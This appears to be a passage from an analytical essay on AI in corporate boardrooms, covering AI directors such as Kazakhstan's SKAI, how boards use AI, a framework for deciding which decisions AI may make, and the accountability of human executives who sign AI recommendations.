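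British directors have a duty to exercise independent judgment, which seems to rule out signing every recommendation. The duty would be hard to enforce while the recommendations were good, because a signature doesn't show whether a director agreed after careful thought or never read the paper.

### An observer, a director and a chief executive

International Holding Company, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, created a board observer position for an AI system called Aiden Insight. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, reports that the system follows live discussions and offers analysis and recommendations. A board observer normally has no vote, so any influence it has depends on whether the directors listen to it.

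In August 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon named a program called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary, and newspapers called the program an AI CEO. The title alone is weak evidence that the program controlled anything. NetDragon described it partly as a data hub and analytical tool for daily operations, and the parent company kept its human chief executive.

Kazakhstan went furthest in October 2025, when its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented a system called SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights (Samruk-Kazyna, *First in the Region*, 2025). SKAI analyzes regulations, board decisions going back to 2008 and other documents. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that it "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. That meeting reviewed the fund's results over nine months, according to a notice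 from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*. Voting on a report of past results takes much less judgment than voting on a new investment.

SKAI's legal position is doubtful. Ospanov, a lawyer in the region, points out that Kazakh law allows only natural persons to be directors and forbids them to delegate their work. People have to upload SKAI's documents and set up its participation, and somebody would have to sign its ballot if the board voted by post. A court could see this as delegation. Ospanov advises investors who do deals with the fund to get a written promise of compensation if a court cancels a decision SKAI took part in. Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment illegal.

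Official descriptions of SKAI's role differ. Samruk-Kazyna told the stock exchange that it had elected SKAI as an independent director, but the *Board of Directors* page on its website lists SKAI separately from the four independent directors. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft listing document for the national railway company, calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis".

Even a valid vote would give SKAI little power. The board has eight members including SKAI, so under ordinary majority voting SKAI's vote changes the result only when the other seven split four to three. The prime minister chairs the board, and the government, as the only shareholder, can replace the board's members. To tell whether SKAI has any real authority, an outsider would need to know how often other members changed their minds after seeing its analysis.

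In November 2026, authorities detained the fund's chief executive, who also sat on the board, on suspicion of a corruption-related offense. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports no connection with SKAI, and a suspicion is not a finding of guilt. But the case shows a practical difference between the two board members, since investigators can detain and question only the human one.

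### What boards do now

Most boards use AI to prepare for decisions, not to make them. Birchall reports that they mostly use it to summarize board papers and tidy up minutes. In April 2026 Lloyds became the first FTSE 100 company to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Its directors and executives reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and analyze issues before meetings. At another company, which makes many acquisitions, a director asks AI to argue against every deal.

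Mark Freebairn, who runs the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that giving a bot a seat and a vote is still "very uncommon". But some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. A system that settles tied votes has more real authority than SKAI probably does, even without a seat, so counting AI directors would miss some of the most important cases.

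Boards have been slower to write rules. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026), a World Economic Forum article, cites a July 2026 Deloitte report showing that nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled or standardized the use of AI in board work, and that most had no AI policy specifically for the board. Jørgensen and Birchall both report that 49% of directors say their boards are reviewing which decisions people should keep. The figure comes from a single survey by Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards and employs Jørgensen, so it may overstate how common these reviews are.

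Jørgensen also suggests that courts and investors may start to judge directors by what AI could have told them. If AI would have found a supplier's hidden debts in ten minutes, a director could no longer easily blame a lack of time for missing them. This could help people with good judgment but little financial training to become directors. It could also put candidates off by making the job riskier, in which case companies might have to pay directors more.

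### Sorting decisions

A company could simply give each decision to whoever makes it more cheaply. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model this choice and include the risks of unreliable work, broken rules and a damaged reputation. But they leave out who has the right to decide and who is accountable. Four questions can fill the gap:

1. **Can the company reverse the decision?** Estimate how long this would take and what it would cost.
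2. **Can someone check the recommendation before the loss becomes large?** A small trial counts as a check.
3. **Who bears the loss if the decision is wrong?** Include workers, customers and towns as well as shareholders.
4. **Who will answer for it?** Name a person who has the power to reject the recommendation and something to lose.

If the answers to the first two questions are yes and the company itself bears the loss, AI can decide within limits that a named person sets. If either answer is no, a person should decide. If the loss would fall mainly on outsiders, or the person proposing the decision would personally gain from it, someone else should approve the decision. If nobody fits the description in question 4, the company should fix that before using the system.

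| | Price change | Plant closure | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible? | Within hours | No | Until signing; afterward only at a loss |
| Possible to check first? | Yes, in a few regions | Partly, with a trial | Debts and contracts, but not future savings |
| Who bears the loss? | Company A | Workers and the town, as well as Company A | Shareholders |
| Who answers? | Head of pricing, for the limits | Chief executive | Board |
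| Who decides? | AI, within limits | Chief executive, with board approval | Board |

Company A makes 10,000 small price changes a year on spare parts. If a manager spent 15 minutes on each at $119 an hour, approval would cost about $300,000 a year, or $30 per change. Most mistakes would cost less than that to correct. The head of pricing could instead let AI change any price by up to 5% and have the system stop if weekly profit falls by $50,000. Prices in a one-year contract with a large dealer need different treatment because Company A could not reverse them until the contract ended.

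**Plant closure.** A division head could approve the $5 million trial of moving one production line, because the line could be moved back. The chief executive should decide whether to close the plant, and should be able to explain, without the AI's memo, which facts would reverse that choice. An executive who doesn't know how sensitive the result is hasn't really made the decision. For example, if the yearly saving were $30 million instead of $39 million, the payback would lengthen from 4.1 years to 5.3.

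**Acquisition.** The chief executive might gain personally from a purchase, because pay rises with company size. Under the cube-root rule, buying the $400 million compressor manufacturer would raise the going rate for Company A's chief executive by less than 1%, but a $10 billion acquisition would raise it by about 14%. The board should therefore make the final decision on acquisitions. It should also write its own instructions for the AI, since a system the deal team set up may answer only the questions the team wanted to ask.

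Company A can also separate the right to stop a deal from the right to approve it. It could adopt a rule that any undisclosed debt over $10 million halts the purchase until the directors have read about it. AI could search for such debts and halt the purchase without a vote. A mistaken halt would usually delay the purchase by a few days, but the company could lose tens of millions of dollars if it approved a deal by mistake.

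### Paying someone to answer without deciding

An executive who has lost real authority no longer supplies the judgment the company used to pay for. They supply only their name and a willingness to be held accountable for decisions, which supervising doctors and fund directors often provide for a few thousand dollars a year.

That fee would be too low if the signer could lose a career. A manager who earns $1 million a year elsewhere might lose $8 million in future income after a public failure. If the chance of such a failure is 3% a year, the expected loss is $240,000 a year, so the manager should refuse to sign for less. That amount is many times a doctor's fee but only 1.5% of the chief executive's $16 million.

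Paying the signer more would not improve the decisions. The threat of losing a well-paid job makes executives careful only if care can change the result. If the signer has no time to understand the plans or no power to reject them, the threat just adds risk that the company has to pay someone to bear.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. For example, an executive who approved a bad acquisition might resign while the company keeps using the system that valued it.

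A board can test whether an executive is really deciding by adding a few deliberately flawed plans to the 60 that arrive each year, and withdrawing them before anyone acts on them. Someone who normally catches 80% of flaws would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 tests. If Company A's chief executive missed all five, the board should either send the executive fewer plans or stop paying for judgment on them.

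When executives lose control over a decision, other people gain it, and some of the pay may move with it. At Company A, the old plant would close if the system's payback limit were five years and stay open if it were four. An engineer who set the limit would in effect decide what happened to 1,400 jobs, perhaps without knowing it. A company should treat such settings as executive decisions, with a named owner and a record of every change.

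Owners could also gain control. A family with most of the shares might set the system's goals itself and hire a cheaper chief executive to act on the results. But if the directors usually follow the family's instructions, British law may treat those giving them as shadow directors, who can owe duties without holding the title, and this makes it harder to take control without responsibility.

The AI supplier might have the most influence. A model update that changed how risk is weighed could alter recommendations at hundreds of companies at once, although nobody at the supplier would sign any of the plans. Company A could rerun 20 old decisions through the model after each update and investigate any that changed. If the company could not switch suppliers, the supplier could raise its price and collect part of what the company had saved on executives.

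### Should people keep the final say?

The best argument for human authority is that it keeps someone informed and accountable. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall that a bot "cannot be held personally responsible in law". People who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to look for problems. Athey and colleagues show that people also have less reason to look when they lose the final say.

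A critic could object that a company can pay damages itself, and that punishing someone who could not have prevented a failure only looks like accountability. This is a good objection for price changes, where the company can compensate anyone who loses out. It is much less convincing for the plant closure, because money would not fully repair the damage to the town, and the people affected have a reasonable claim to hear the reasons from someone who could have chosen differently.

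The case against human authority starts with evidence that people use AI badly. Alex Moehring, a researcher at Purdue University, told Peter Krass that people in two of his studies consistently failed to make the best use of AI predictions. In the hiring study described earlier, managers who more often overrode a test hired people who left sooner. People may also have bad motives. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models a decision-maker who wants the AI to be wrong, either to look superior or to share the blame. In this model, a less accurate AI sometimes leads to better decisions because the person relies on it less.

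Moehring's studies cover systems that sort cases into categories, not generative AI. Together with the hiring study, they support giving AI more authority over Company A's prices and dealer credit, but not over a plant closure. Freebairn asks how anyone can test whether an algorithm's answer is right. For one-off decisions, there is still no good way to do this in advance.

Human authority is worth its cost only if the person who holds it has time to use it. Spending 20 hours on each of the 60 plans would take 40% of the chief executive's working year. Company A could instead make division heads responsible for deciding the 48 smaller plans and accountable for the results, so that the chief executive could spend 20 hours on each of the other 12.
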